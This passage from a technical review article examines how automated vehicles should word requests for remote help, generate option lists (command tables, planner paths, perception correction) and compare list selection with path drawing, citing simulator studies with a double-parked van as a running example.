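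That goes further than the experiment supports. Nobody had to take over, and Colley and colleagues say it is unclear whether participants could have steered through the roadworks. The questions were also a poor test of whether giving a reason helps, since "roadwork ahead" contains no information about, for example, the colour of another car. Only the question about the speed limit showed a clear difference between any two groups. Sixteen of the 25 people whose display included the speed limit answered correctly, compared with 2 of the 25 who saw only the request and the reason.

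An older experiment, *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), did measure driving. In it, 64 students drove a simulated car that braked by itself for obstacles. About a second before it braked, a voice said "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead", a combination of the two, or nothing. Students who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard the combination.

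According to the abstract, the "why" message improved driving, but the results are less favourable. "Obstacle ahead" made no difference by itself and helped only when the voice also announced the braking. Koo and colleagues suspect that the braking announcement alone encouraged drivers to leave responsibility to the car. The other five measures, including collisions, showed no significant differences. The paper also reports that the combined message made drivers feel worse, but its mood averages run in the opposite direction to the scale it describes, so this finding is uncertain. None of these messages was a request for help, since the car braked regardless and the student was already driving.

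*The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design* (Xie and Yuan, 2024) reports the most favourable result for a takeover. Twenty drivers in a simulator had to avoid roadworks after a takeover request less than six seconds before a collision. With a panel that showed traffic, navigation and the state of the system, 60% succeeded. When the panel also explained the car's behaviour and the hazard ahead, 80% succeeded, and the average reaction time fell from 5.0 to 4.5 seconds. The difference in success was only four drivers, though, and everyone tried the displays in turn, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

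Giving a reason can also slow people down. Colley and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which adding the alert "Fog" made takeovers slower but more comfortable. Researchers are still comparing more detailed requests with plain ones. For example, the simulator experiment in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) uses a buzzer and the text "Please take over" as its baseline.

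### Watching the road and dropping in

A driver who takes over has to steer and brake whatever the cause, so knowing that fog caused the handover doesn't change the job much. A remote assistant has to solve the particular problem that stopped the vehicle, and doesn't know what it is without being told the reason. This is probably the main explanation for the difference between the off-road trials and the driving studies.

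The driver can also see most of the likely causes. Colley and colleagues told their participants to follow the whole ride attentively, so when the request appeared, they had been watching the road for 50 seconds and were approaching a construction site. "Roadwork ahead" gave them little new information. A remote operator, however, has seen none of the approach. In the robot experiments too, explanations mattered particularly for errors that people couldn't see. If this is right, a failed roof sensor is worth reporting to everyone, but "obstacle ahead" is of little use to anyone who can see the obstacle.

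Drivers also have less time to take in an explanation. One of Wiehr and colleagues' spoken explanations described a red car's erratic lane changes, suggested that its driver might be ill or drunk, and told the participant to take over before the construction zone. It is 35 words long in English and takes about 14 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. In the version without advance notice, participants heard it at the start of a 15-second window. A remote operator looking at a stationary car could read the same words in about nine seconds and reread them if necessary.

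None of these experiments tested the same messages on both drivers and remote operators, so the comparison is an inference. It also applies less well to remote driving, where the operator must both find out what went wrong and prepare to steer.

### What was detected, what blocks the car and how sure it is

The "reason" for a request can mean several things. For the van, it could be what the car detected (a stationary van with its hazard lights on), the rule or limit that blocks the car (the rule about the solid line), or the software's uncertainty about whether the van is parked or waiting in traffic.

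The operator knows from the detection to look at the van. They know from the rule that the car needs permission, which extra video can't replace, and from the uncertainty what to check before giving it. An operator who knows only about the detection has to guess what help the car needs and what to check.

Most of the messages in these studies contained only one or two of these parts:

| Message | What was detected | What blocks the system | How sure it is |
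|---|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle ahead" (Koo and colleagues) | An obstacle | Not given | Not given |
| "Roadwork ahead" (Colley and colleagues) | Roadworks | Not given | Not given |
| Explanation about the red car (Wiehr and colleagues) | A car that has changed lanes three times | Not given | Its driver "may be" ill or drunk |
| "Plan failure" (Scholtz and colleagues) | Not given | The planned course didn't work | Not given |
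| "Stopped In Congestion - Possible Assistance Needed" (Bogg and Birrell) | Congestion | Not given | Unsure whether it needs help |

The driving studies therefore mostly tested descriptions of things that people could see through the windscreen, so their weak results are little evidence about whether stating a rule or a limit helps. Orientation time was shortest with the off-road message, which did state a limit, in two words, but this may be because the problems it accompanied were easier.

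The vehicle's information about the blocking rule should also be its most reliable. Its software can be wrong about a van, but it has direct access to the rule that stopped it from planning a path across the line. A message can therefore usually state the rule as a fact. "Cannot proceed" is not enough, because it could equally mean a prohibited manoeuvre, a gap that is too narrow or a broken sensor.

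Uncertainty is harder to word. "Possible assistance needed" shows that the software is uncertain about the outcome, but not whether it is also uncertain that there is congestion. A percentage such as "parked: 60%" is useful only if the van is parked in about 60% of such cases, and the software's percentages may well be unreliable in unusual scenes. It is usually simpler to give the two possibilities, parked or waiting in traffic, so that the operator can look for a courier or for brake lights further along the queue.

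### Marking the obstacle on the video

A request can also mark the problem with a box or an outline. In Schrank and colleagues' experiment with the shuttle at a junction, boxes around relevant road users reduced collisions and workload. Highlighting worked less well for drivers taking over in a study by Eriksson and colleagues, which Xie and Yuan describe. A sphere marking the obstacle didn't improve the drivers' decisions, and it led to more unnecessary braking. Other displays in that study went beyond marking the problem by telling drivers what to do.

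Differences between the two tasks could explain this. The shuttle could wait, and the boxes helped people keep track of several moving vehicles. A driver coming up behind an obstacle has only seconds to react and can probably see it already. A bright sphere adds urgency without showing whether the next lane is free, and braking is the obvious response.

Colley and colleagues still favour guiding people's attention over sending them more data. They note that a vehicle with all the relevant information might not need to hand over at all. When the display highlighted objects, people answered questions about the scene no worse than with the other displays, but no better than when they received no request.

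An outline also lets a remote operator check the vehicle's diagnosis, a use that none of these experiments tested. In a British trial, an automated vehicle stopped because it had mistaken a cloud of exhaust smoke for a solid object. An operator told "object in lane" would have looked for an object, but one shown an outline around the smoke would have seen the mistake almost immediately.

The outline should therefore mark exactly what the written reason refers to, which for the robotaxi is the van. It shouldn't darken or crop the rest of the picture, because the operator also needs to see the courier on the steps.

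### When the stated cause is wrong

People tend to follow the message. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. The message influenced them more than anything else on the screen, including the timer. This is good when the message is right, but Bogg and Birrell don't report how people handled wrong messages, so we can't tell from these figures how often an operator would catch a mistake.

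A system that has misread the scene is likely to make mistakes when it explains why it needs help, because it relies on the same misreading. In 2019, Waymo recorded 110 disengagements in California, in which a test car handed control to a human, and 61 of them involved perception problems such as failing to detect an object correctly. These figures are old and come from cars with a safety driver.

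A message can also mislead even when it is accurate. Suppose people are standing in the road around someone who has been hurt. The car detects every person but doesn't recognize what they are doing, and it reports that pedestrians are blocking its path. A human driver would often edge forward through an ordinary crowd, and an operator who has read only "pedestrians" might approve that here.

Some errors are tolerable if the reason usually saves time. Call *q* the share of stated reasons that are wrong, *s* the time a correct reason saves and *c* the time a wrong one costs. Stating the reason saves time on average if

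(1 − *q*) × *s* > *q* × *c*, or *q* < *s* / (*s* + *c*)

Suppose a correct reason saves the operator 20 seconds and a wrong one wastes a minute before the operator notices. Stating the reason then saves time on average as long as fewer than 25% are wrong. If some operators never notice and leave the car standing behind the van, so that a wrong reason wastes three minutes on average, the limit falls to 10%. As with the choice of facts, the calculation doesn't cover injuries. It should also be done separately for each reason, since software may recognise a closed road almost every time and a parked van much less often.

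A company can measure *q* by asking operators to confirm or correct the cause when they close a request, which takes a click or two. Operators can be wrong too, so somebody should check a sample against the recordings. If a reason is wrong too often, the message can report only what the car detected and leave the interpretation to the operator. When the software can't identify the cause, it should send "cause unknown" with the last manoeuvre it attempted, even though the off-road trials suggest that such requests take a long time. A made-up cause would send the operator looking in the wrong place and spoil any list of options derived from it.

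### Two messages for the van

A poor message for the double-parked van would be:

> Perception error. Obstacle ahead. Assistance required.

A message that reports only a perception error, an obstacle and a need for assistance doesn't tell the operator what help to give. The operator can already see the obstacle, and the request itself shows that the car needs assistance. "Perception error" might help an engineer who reads the log later.

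A better message would be:

> The vehicle has stopped behind a van with its hazard lights on. It is unclear whether the van is parked or waiting in traffic. Passing it requires permission to cross the solid line.

This message takes about seven seconds to read, compared with perhaps two for the poor version, but it probably saves an operator who has just joined at least five seconds of looking around. The first sentence states what the car detected, the second what the operator should check, and the third what the car needs if the van is parked. The message leaves out how long the car has been standing there because the timer on the screen already shows it.

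Operators who see this situation twenty times a day won't need full sentences. Koo and colleagues recommend abbreviated messages with meanings agreed on beforehand. A trained operator could manage with "Van, hazards on. Parked or queueing? Solid line: permission needed." A driver in the seat with six seconds left to act should get a much shorter message, such as "Take over. Van ahead."

The better message also works reasonably well when the software is wrong. Suppose the software wrongly classifies the van as waiting in traffic, with high confidence. A message that says only "stopped in traffic" gives the operator a reason to wait. "Stopped behind a van with its hazard lights on, probably in traffic" contains the same mistake but keeps the observation separate from the guess. Drivers in an ordinary queue don't usually put their hazard lights on, so an operator who notices the mismatch has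 a reason to look for the courier.

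## Drawing up the list of options

The message about the van tells the operator what to check and what permission the car needs. A list of options adds the possible answers, so the operator can click "pass on the left" instead of drawing a path round the van.

To produce such a list, designers can write a fixed table that links each reason for a request to a few commands, have the vehicle's planning software compute possible paths, or have the vehicle prompt the person to identify an object and then plan again with the answer. The main test of any list is its coverage, the share of requests for which it contains an acceptable action.

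### Commands from a fixed table

A fixed table needs reasons a vehicle might need help and some commands for each. For *Toward the Design of a Tele-assistance User Interface for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tener and Lanir (2023) first collected these reasons by interviewing 14 experts, then sorted the answers into eight categories. Road obstacles came up most often, with 40 mentions, ten of them about stationary vehicles. The design team then brainstormed nearly 40 commands, including "Ignore this sign" and "Call a tow truck".

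For their next study, *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tener and Lanir (2024) collected commands from 17 people, nearly all of whom had operated ground vehicles remotely. The participants watched nine simulated scenes of 30 to 60 seconds, such as a tree across the road, a busy junction and a passenger who felt ill. The researchers described a tenth scenario, a flat tyre, in words. For each scenario, participants said which high-level commands they would use.

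The researchers merged answers that meant the same thing, such as "continue" and "go ahead". They dropped any command that fewer than three people had mentioned for a scenario and sorted the rest by number of mentions. A designer can now look up "tree blocking the road" and read off a list that includes passing it on the left or right, which became buttons such as "Bypass from Left". These were some of the totals across all ten scenarios:

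| Command | Mentions | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Take manual control | 72 | The operator steers and brakes |
| Continue | 51 | The vehicle drives on after a stop |
| Reroute | 45 | The vehicle changes its route or destination |
| Pull over | 41 | The vehicle stops at the side of the road |
| Bypass | 39 | The vehicle passes an obstacle on the left or right |
| Contact a third party | 39 | The operator calls the police, an ambulance or a tow truck |
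| Contact passenger | 38 | The operator talks to the people on board |
| Progress slowly | 19 | The vehicle creeps forward, ready to stop |
| Stop and wait | 12 | The vehicle stays where it is for a while |

The most common answer was to drive the car manually instead of giving it commands. The 17 participants each considered ten scenarios, and they mentioned manual control in about two in five of the 170 cases. Habit may explain part of this, since seven of them had gained most of their experience with military vehicles. But a company like Waymo, which has no remote drivers, would need another fallback for those cases, such as sending someone to the car.

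The totals also depend on the scenarios. None of the ten included a double-parked van, for example, to which "stop and wait" is an obvious response.

Seven of the participants later looked at screens showing the commands that the group had suggested for three of the scenarios. Five were reluctant to use "Continue" with a tree across the road. Three thought a U-turn made no sense there, because the road was one-way and the ground beside it might be too muddy. A table that pools everyone's suggestions can easily contain some that most operators would refuse, so it's worth asking operators whether they would refuse the option in each row.

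Real situations also often belong in more than one row. The van fits two of the eight categories, stationary vehicles and cases where the car must break a traffic rule. Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, collected 105 scenarios from 13 people who manage traffic, safety and events at an exhibition centre in Birmingham. In 87 of them, the vehicle would have difficulty with at least two of perceiving, manoeuvring and deciding at once. For example, staff sometimes send traffic through the car parks to make room for a longer queue, so a vehicle would have to recognise the staff and their temporary signs and then change its route.

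Writing a row for every combination soon becomes impractical, as eight categories already make 28 pairs. Designers don't need every row, because coverage depends on how often situations occur, and the Birmingham catalogue shows only that they are possible. The catalogue includes an unattended horse, for example, but leaving it out of the table would reduce coverage very little in most cities.

### The table on a tablet

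Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, turned the commands into a tablet interface. The middle of the screen shows the vehicle from behind and above. A menu beside it has two tabs. One lists the contextual commands, which the table links to the detected reason for needing help. The other lists all commands in groups, with a search button, in case the software has detected the wrong reason.

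Some commands open a short dialogue. After "Reroute", for example, the operator can look for an alternative route, cancel, or confirm. Another button switches to remote driving.

Tener and Lanir state openly that the contextual tab relies on the vehicle usually being able to recognise a situation it can't resolve. If the vehicle gets the situation wrong, the right command may appear only under "all commands", and the operator has to know that it exists and look for it.

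Fourteen people experienced in remote operation tried a click-through prototype of 175 screens, working through a police roadblock, a busy junction and an obstacle on the road. Thirteen considered it realistic to guide a vehicle with commands, while the other thought it could work only where every vehicle was automated. Four of the 13 said it depended on the situation, and one of these estimated that commands would be enough in "7 out of 10 cases", a figure the study did not measure.

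Four people rejected the suggested U-turn at the busy junction because it wouldn't get the vehicle through, and four had made the same objection in the 2024 check. But several remarks appear almost word for word in both papers, so the two sets of objections may come partly from the same interviews and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

On a standard usability questionnaire where lower scores are better, the prototype scored 2.78 overall, close to the benchmark of 2.82 from earlier studies. Information quality was worse than its benchmark, at 3.46 against 3.02. Only 14 people took part and their answers varied widely, so this gap could easily be due to chance. The prototype also lacked most error handling, which probably worsened the score. But the interviews suggest a real problem. The buttons named the actions without giving their consequences, and participants wanted to know how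 "Reroute" would change the arrival time and how far "Progress Slowly" would take the vehicle.

### Paths from the vehicle's planner

Planning software can produce options for a street that no designer foresaw. Majstorović and Diermeyer (2023), in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, describe an algorithm for this. It starts from the vehicle's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it may drive itself. Behind the van, no path within those conditions leads forward, but several lie just outside them. The algorithm looks for these and asks the operator to approve one:

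1. The vehicle stops, requests help and adds the van to a temporary version of its map.
2. It enlarges the area in which it may plan. In the simulations, it could add bus driveways, parking areas, pavements, unpaved ground and the road beyond a solid line.
3. It searches the enlarged map for the best routes to its target, usually up to three.
4. It turns each route into a path that a car can physically follow. The method, called RRT*, grows a tree of short random movements and keeps improving its branches. The software uses only curves that a car can steer, forwards or in reverse.
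5. It sends the paths to the operator, shows which rule or limit each one would suspend, and highlights the one with the lowest cost.
6. The operator picks a path. If the choice is valid, the vehicle drives it and remains responsible for safety, while the operator answers for the legality of breaking the rule. If the choice isn't valid, the vehicle asks again.
7. Once past the obstacle, the vehicle returns to its normal limits.

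If the search finds no route at all, the algorithm reports an error, "Zero candidates found".

For each stretch of road, the cost combines distance with how acceptable it is to drive there:

Cost = *w*₁ × distance + *w*₂ / preference

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how long a detour is worth taking to stay on a more acceptable surface. In the simulations, bus driveways were preferred most, followed by parking areas, pavements, unpaved ground and crossing a solid line.

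That order would work badly for the van. Suppose the preferences run from 5 down to 1, *w*₁ is 1 per metre and *w*₂ is 60. A 30-metre path along the pavement scores 30 + 60/3 = 50, and one of the same length across the solid line scores 30 + 60/1 = 90. The system would highlight the lower-scoring path, along the pavement where the courier is walking. Majstorović and Diermeyer chose the order for a test and call for expert workshops to settle which limits a vehicle may change.

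The formula for preference has another flaw, at least as printed. It adds up the values of all the limits that a stretch of road would suspend. A stretch that involved both the pavement and the solid line would get a preference of 4 and a cost of 45, which is lower than the cost of either alone. Adding a penalty for each suspended limit would avoid this.

Majstorović and Diermeyer offer more than one path because an operator may find the top-ranked one too risky. They usually stop at three because too many choices could cause stress. Three paths are useful only if they differ. Earlier planners generated many paths, grouped similar ones, and showed the operator one from each group. Without a step like this, an operator might get three slightly different curves round the left side of the van.

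A path planner also leaves out every option that isn't a path, so designers have to manually add options such as waiting for the courier or calling the passenger. So far, Majstorović and Diermeyer have tested the algorithm only in simulation. It found two paths in one scenario and only one in another, and that single path involved suspending two limits.

Industry has worked on similar lists. *User Interface for Recommending Remote Assistance Actions* (Winter and Nihalani, 2025), a European patent application filed by Waymo, describes a car that meets a stranded vehicle in the middle of a junction. The operator sees two paths drawn on the picture. Path A goes round the stranded vehicle, with 94% confidence and 15 minutes of extra travel. Path B turns into another street, with 98% confidence and 25 extra minutes. The application is evidence that Waymo's designers have considered such a screen,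 but not that Waymo's operators use one.

Those numbers are hard to use. If confidence means the chance of completing the path, then B takes ten minutes longer and lowers the chance of failure by four percentage points. A is the better choice on average unless a failure would lose more than 250 minutes (10 / 0.04). An operator can't work that out in a few seconds, and would also need to know whether "failure" means another request for help or a collision.

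The application also describes removing paths below a confidence threshold before the operator sees them. But a vehicle may have requested help because none of its paths reached the confidence it needs to act alone. The threshold for showing a path must therefore be lower than the threshold for driving it without help, or the list will be empty in those cases.

### Asking what the object is

A planner can't offer a sensible path if the vehicle's perception of what is in front of it is wrong. Feiler and Diermeyer (2021), in *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle Remotely*, argue that planners usually search all the free space, so if a planner misses a path that exists, the error is probably in perception. They propose that the operator correct the perception and let the vehicle plan again.

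Such mistakes are hard to eliminate. Detection software reports an object when its confidence passes some threshold. A low threshold produces more false alarms, and a high one makes the vehicle miss more real objects. Since missing an object can cause a crash, designers accept some false alarms. The vehicle may also detect something real that doesn't matter, such as packaging or steam from a drain.

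In this method, called perception modification, the operator sees the video with the detected objects drawn over it. The operator clicks on the ground to outline an area that is safe to drive through, and the software tags every detection inside it as "ignored". In planning mode, the vehicle shows the path it would now take but stays still. If the path looks right, the operator switches to driving mode. The vehicle then moves at limited speed while the operator watches the marked area and withdraws the correction if anything enters it. The vehicle still handles everything outside that area.

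A later version offers a choice of answers. In *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), the vehicle classes the marked area as either free space or an obstacle. On Tener and Lanir's tablet, the operator selects an object and labels it "free space", "static object" or "dynamic object". The vehicle could drive through free space, go round a static object, and keep clear of where a dynamic object might move.

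Classifying the van as "free space" would be dangerously wrong. Classifying it as a "static object" would establish that it is parked, but the car still wouldn't be allowed to cross the line. The software may have detected the path on the left but be forbidden to take it, so the argument that a missing path usually means a perception error doesn't hold here.

The operator could also correct the vehicle's prediction of what an object will do. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) lists predicted movements, along with the map and the drivable area, among what perception modification could cover. Waymo's patent application claims a very similar method. If the vehicle predicts that a stranded car is about to drive on, the operator can suppress the prediction and may then receive an updated path. The robotaxi may be waiting for the van to move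 off, in which case this correction would suit it well.

The evidence for perception modification is thin. Feiler and Diermeyer tested it in five kinds of simulated case, including a false detection one metre in front of a real object. The method got the vehicle moving again when the obstacle was false, and the operator recognised when the vehicle was right to stop. Feiler and Diermeyer expected a lower workload than with remote driving but did not measure it. Kerbl and Diermeyer (2026) have since presented an extension and a proof of concept in *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely*.

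The three methods cover different problems:

| Situation | Fixed table | Planner's paths | Question about the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag mistaken for a rock | "Continue", if the vehicle accepts it | A needless detour | "Free space" solves it |
| Van beside a solid line | "Bypass from Left" | A path that shows the rule it breaks | Settles whether the van is parked, but gives no permission |
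| Passenger feels ill | Contact, pull over or reroute | Nothing useful | Nothing useful |
| Staff direct traffic through a car park | Probably no row | A path, if the planner may use car parks | Nothing useful |

To handle all four, a service must combine these approaches. The table can supply actions such as waiting and calling, and the planner can compute which manoeuvres are possible on this street. When the uncertainty is about what the vehicle has detected, the service can first ask the person about the object.

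### How many options are worth reading

Coverage also determines whether a list repays its reading time. Call *r* the time to read the list, *e* the time to click an option, *h* the time to enter an instruction by hand, and *C* the coverage. With a list, the average time is

*r* + *C* × *e* + (1 − *C*) × *h*

Without one it is *h*, so the list saves time if

*C* > *r* / (*h* − *e*)

Suppose three options take four seconds to read, a click takes one second and drawing a path takes 15. The list then saves time on average if it covers more than 29% of requests. Twelve options would take 16 seconds to read at the same pace, which is longer than drawing a path, so that list wouldn't save time even if it covered every request.

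The same numbers can be used to decide whether to add a fourth option. It takes about 1.3 seconds to read and saves 14 seconds when it is the only acceptable one, so adding it saves time overall only if that happens in at least about one request in ten. Options needed less often belong under "all commands". Trained operators read familiar buttons faster, so their list can be slightly longer.

Coverage falls when the vehicle gives the wrong reason. Suppose 10% of reasons are wrong, and the list contains an acceptable option 95% of the time when the reason is right but only 30% when it is wrong. Overall coverage is then 88.5%. If designers put "pass" on the list for a traffic jam as well as the one for a parked vehicle, the 30% might rise to 80%, and overall coverage to 93.5%. Reasons that the software often confuses should therefore share their most important options.

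The formula assumes that operators notice when nothing on the list is acceptable. Some will settle for a poor option because it is there, so the share of requests in which someone clicks an option overstates coverage. A better way to measure coverage is to show operators recorded requests without the list, ask what they would do, and check whether the list contained that action.

### Order and consequences

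In Tener and Lanir's 2024 design, the commands that participants had mentioned most for a scenario came first. That is reasonable for a first version, but the commands people mention in an interview aren't necessarily the ones they would choose on the job. Majstorović and Diermeyer's planner ranks paths by cost, so the order can change between requests.

Operators who handle dozens of requests a day will learn where the buttons are, so changing the order would make wrong clicks more likely. Keeping common commands in fixed places is probably safer, for instance with "wait" always at the top. When a command isn't possible, its button can stay in place but turn grey and show a reason, such as "gap too narrow", so that the operator doesn't waste time looking for it.

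Each option should also state what the vehicle will do when the operator clicks it. "Progress Slowly" confused participants in both of Tener and Lanir's evaluations because it could mean creeping forward until told to stop or moving a fixed distance. One participant suggested defining it as moving half a metre and then stopping. Another possibility was that the vehicle would move only while the operator held the button down. Either would work if the label makes clear which one applies.

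For a manoeuvre, the consequences worth stating are usually any rule it breaks, the time it adds and where the vehicle will next need the operator's input. A path drawn on the video shows the rest. A preview like the one in Feiler and Diermeyer's planning mode is worth the extra click when the action is hard to undo, but it would be a nuisance for "wait".

### Rejecting the whole list

A list should always include a "none of these" button. Without it, an operator who sees no acceptable option has to pick the least bad one or work out how to leave the screen. The button should lead straight to the other ways of helping, such as the full set of commands, a tool for drawing a path and, where the service has it, remote driving. One teleoperator also wanted to "raise a ticket", passing the problem to someone else when she couldn't solve it. The vehicle should stay safely stopped in the meantime.

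Stopping the vehicle should be separate from the list of options, because an operator may need to do it after choosing one. Several teleoperators wanted a physical emergency button apart from the tablet, and one had worked with a button that used its own network channel. But if the robotaxi stops halfway past the van, it will be in the oncoming lane, so the operator also needs a command to abandon the manoeuvre and bring the car back behind the van if there is room.

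The vehicle must also be able to reject an operator's instruction. Tener and Lanir suggest that an operator should be able to override a logical constraint, such as a solid line or a shadow, but not a clear physical obstacle, such as a wall. This works well for rules but is less clear for objects, because the vehicle may mistake a shadow for a wall. Feiler and Diermeyer let the operator overrule the detection and limit the possible damage through low speed and constant supervision. This method is unsuitable when part of the marked area is hidden from the cameras.

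### The list for the van

For the double-parked van, this list could go beneath the written reason:

| Option | What the operator reads beneath it |
|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | Follows if the van moves. Asks again in 60 seconds. |
| Pass on the left | Crosses the solid line for 25 metres when the oncoming lane is clear. |
| Turn round and reroute | Crosses the solid line. Adds 4 minutes. |
| None of these | Opens all commands, path drawing and transfer to a colleague. |

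"Stop" and "contact passenger" stay on the screen throughout, outside the list.

"Wait" covers both a van in traffic and a van whose courier is already walking back. Separate options would be more precise, but the car would do the same thing in both cases, so the operator would gain nothing from reading them. The 60-second limit keeps the car from standing there for ten minutes if the operator has misjudged the van.

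An operator who chooses "Pass on the left" gives the car permission and also tells it that the van is parked, so the operator doesn't have to answer that question separately. The option should appear even if the software classifies the van as probably in traffic, because the operator has to check that guess.

The U-turn is the weakest of the three manoeuvres. It breaks the same rule as passing and takes longer, so it makes sense mainly when the oncoming lane is blocked further ahead. The planner should offer it only if the street is wide enough and the new route reaches the passenger's destination. If operators rarely choose it, designers can move it to the list of all commands.

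"None of these" is for situations missing from the table. The courier may have fallen on the steps, in which case the operator needs to call an ambulance and may have to keep the car where it is. Or a police officer may be waving the car back, and reversing may be the only acceptable action. Both actions are available under all commands, and the operator's choice there gives designers a record of what the list of options lacked.

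## Choosing from a list compared with drawing a path

An operator who clicks "None of these" usually has to enter a path by hand. They can draw a line along the road with a mouse or pen, or click a series of waypoints that the software joins up. Either way, they could route the car past the van along a path that wasn't on the list. Clicking "Pass on the left" ought to be quicker, and a few experiments have measured by how much. The advantage was very large in some and only a few seconds in others, probably because some tasks needed far more drawing.

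### Roadworks with up to four vehicles

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) put 23 people in charge of simulated automated vehicles approaching roadworks on a three-lane road. Participants received help requests from between one and four vehicles at the same moment and had 120 seconds to get them all through. Each vehicle had to cover 600 metres, with a path already set for the first 200. Participants saw the road from above. They could guide only one vehicle at a time but could watch a second in a smaller window.

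Each participant tried three methods. In the first, the software offered up to three paths, depending on the number of lanes, and the participant clicked one. In the second, participants drew a path by dragging the mouse, and in the third they clicked waypoints. The vehicle always controlled its own speed and avoided collisions.

| Measure | Picking a path | Setting waypoints | Drawing a path |
|---|---|---|---|
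| Workload (NASA-TLX, 20-point scales, lower is better) | 6.06 | 7.95 | 9.74 |
| Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| Distance from the lane centre, added up ten times a second (metres) | 290 | 471 | 570 |
| Distance from the lane centre, added up for each metre of progress (metres) | 96 | 132 | 130 |

When people picked paths, they also missed the fewest requests, and stationary vehicles waited the least time for attention. Drawing was the worst method on both measures, and the gap was much larger when four vehicles needed help at once.

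The length of the route explains much of this. At the normal zoom level, a participant needed at least three picks to get one vehicle through, compared with seven waypoint inputs or ten drawn lines. Four vehicles therefore needed 12 picks or 40 lines within the 120 seconds, which allows ten seconds for each pick but only three for each line. Participants could zoom out and draw longer lines, so the difference was probably smaller. Getting past the van takes one path of about 30 metres, which requires only one pick or one short line.

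The software also made drawing harder than necessary. A new line extended the old path only if one of its ends lay within 3.5 metres of that path, and the vehicle set off as soon as the participant released the mouse button. Participants had no quick way to delete a path and stop the vehicle, which Colley and colleagues acknowledge as an omission. It is unclear how much a better drawing tool would have narrowed the gap.

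The lane measurements favour picking from the list because the suggested paths followed the lanes, so anyone who clicked one stayed close to the centre without trying. People who drew a path or set waypoints could hold down a key to snap to the centre, but they had to remember to do it. The first of the two lane measures also penalises slowness, because the total keeps growing while a vehicle stands off-centre. Neither measure would suit the van scenario, where the car has to leave its lane to get past.

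A bigger problem for anyone designing a list is that the suggestions always included at least one correct path. Participants could still choose badly, since the software didn't check whether a path led out of the roadworks. Colley and colleagues assumed that the vehicle could still plan suitable paths but lacked the permission or the confidence to use them. That is realistic for a car that needs permission to cross a solid line, but much less so for one that can't detect the lanes. The researchers recommend offering suggested paths by default and keeping waypoints as a backup.

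The participants were 18 to 28 years old and had never operated a vehicle remotely. Practice would probably make them faster both at drawing a path and at recognising a good suggestion, so it's hard to say which method would benefit more.

The abstract reports that picking led to "the highest usability but lower satisfaction", but this is almost certainly a misreading of the scale, on which lower numbers mean greater satisfaction. Picking scored −1.20, waypoints −0.52 and drawing −0.01. Participants also ranked picking as their most preferred method.

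### How many requests at once?

The same confusion affects the paper's advice on how many requests one person should handle together. Colley and colleagues suggest one to three, then narrow this to two, saying satisfaction was highest there. But in *ROADS*, the average score was −0.86 with one request and −0.47 with two, so people were less satisfied with two. Workload also rose, from 5.50 with one request to 7.77 with two, 8.85 with three and 9.54 with four. People were most comfortable with one request at a time, and the reason to give them more is that the service then needs fewer operators.

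An operator saves time by working on several requests together only if they have nothing to do for the first car while it drives. Suggested paths help because a vehicle can follow each one for up to 185 metres. The van case leaves less opportunity to work on other requests. If the operator has to watch the car while it is across the solid line, as Wolf and colleagues' state diagram requires, they can't look at another request until the car is back in its lane.

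The test is also deliberately hard, because four requests arrive at once. In the queueing example, where one operator receives 30 requests an hour and spends an average of 60 seconds on each, four or more requests are open about 6% of the time. If entering paths by hand raised the average to 75 seconds, that would rise to about 15%. A slower method therefore makes backlogs more common as well as harder to clear.

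Participants with more than one request spent about 30% of their viewing time on the second vehicle's window and only a few per cent on the list of waiting requests. One participant suggested that the main view should switch automatically to the most urgent vehicle after a short warning. That would keep a badly placed car from waiting unnoticed, but it could interrupt an operator halfway through drawing a path. Moving the urgent request to the top of the queue seems safer.

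Another participant wanted to be able to reverse the vehicles at any time, although this was already possible. With suggested paths, people had to hold down the shift key to see the three that led backwards. Options that only appear when a key is pressed can easily go unused, even after a thorough introduction, so a list with hidden options may have lower coverage in practice than in theory.

### One request at a time

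The 18 people in Karlsruhe who rated the mirrors and the map handled their requests one by one. In one condition, they labelled the obstacle as free space, a static object or a dynamic object by pressing one of three buttons. In the others, they drew a path or tapped waypoints with a pen on a touchscreen. Nick and colleagues measured the time from accepting a request to submitting the answer:

| Method | Average time | Workload (NASA-TLX, 1 to 21) |
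|---|---|---|
| Choosing a label | 28.1 seconds | 4.98 |
| Drawing a path | 33.6 seconds | 6.91 |
| Setting waypoints | 36.3 seconds | 6.21 |

The differences in time were not statistically significant (p = 0.135). Workload was significantly lower for choosing a label than for either of the other methods. The paper's abstract reports no significant difference in workload, but its results section does.

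Pressing a button takes a second or two, so even with the fastest method, people spent more than 25 of the 28 seconds watching the film and deciding. No entry method could have saved much of that time. Watching and deciding may take up an even larger share of the time in a new situation, because everyone here saw the same six situations once with each method and got faster as they came to know them.

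Labelling an obstacle is also a different task from choosing a manoeuvre. Someone who labels the van as a static object hasn't said where the car should go or allowed it to cross the line, so part of the five-second advantage over drawing may come from giving a less complete answer. Nick and colleagues don't report how many answers would have got the vehicle moving.

A later experiment at the same institute tested something closer to the list beneath the van. In *Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles*, Nick, Lamesic and Deml (2026) asked 35 people, mostly students, to help a vehicle in filmed scenes with blocked roads or unclear perception. They either selected a manoeuvre suggested by the system or drew a path. The two methods didn't differ significantly in usability or user experience.

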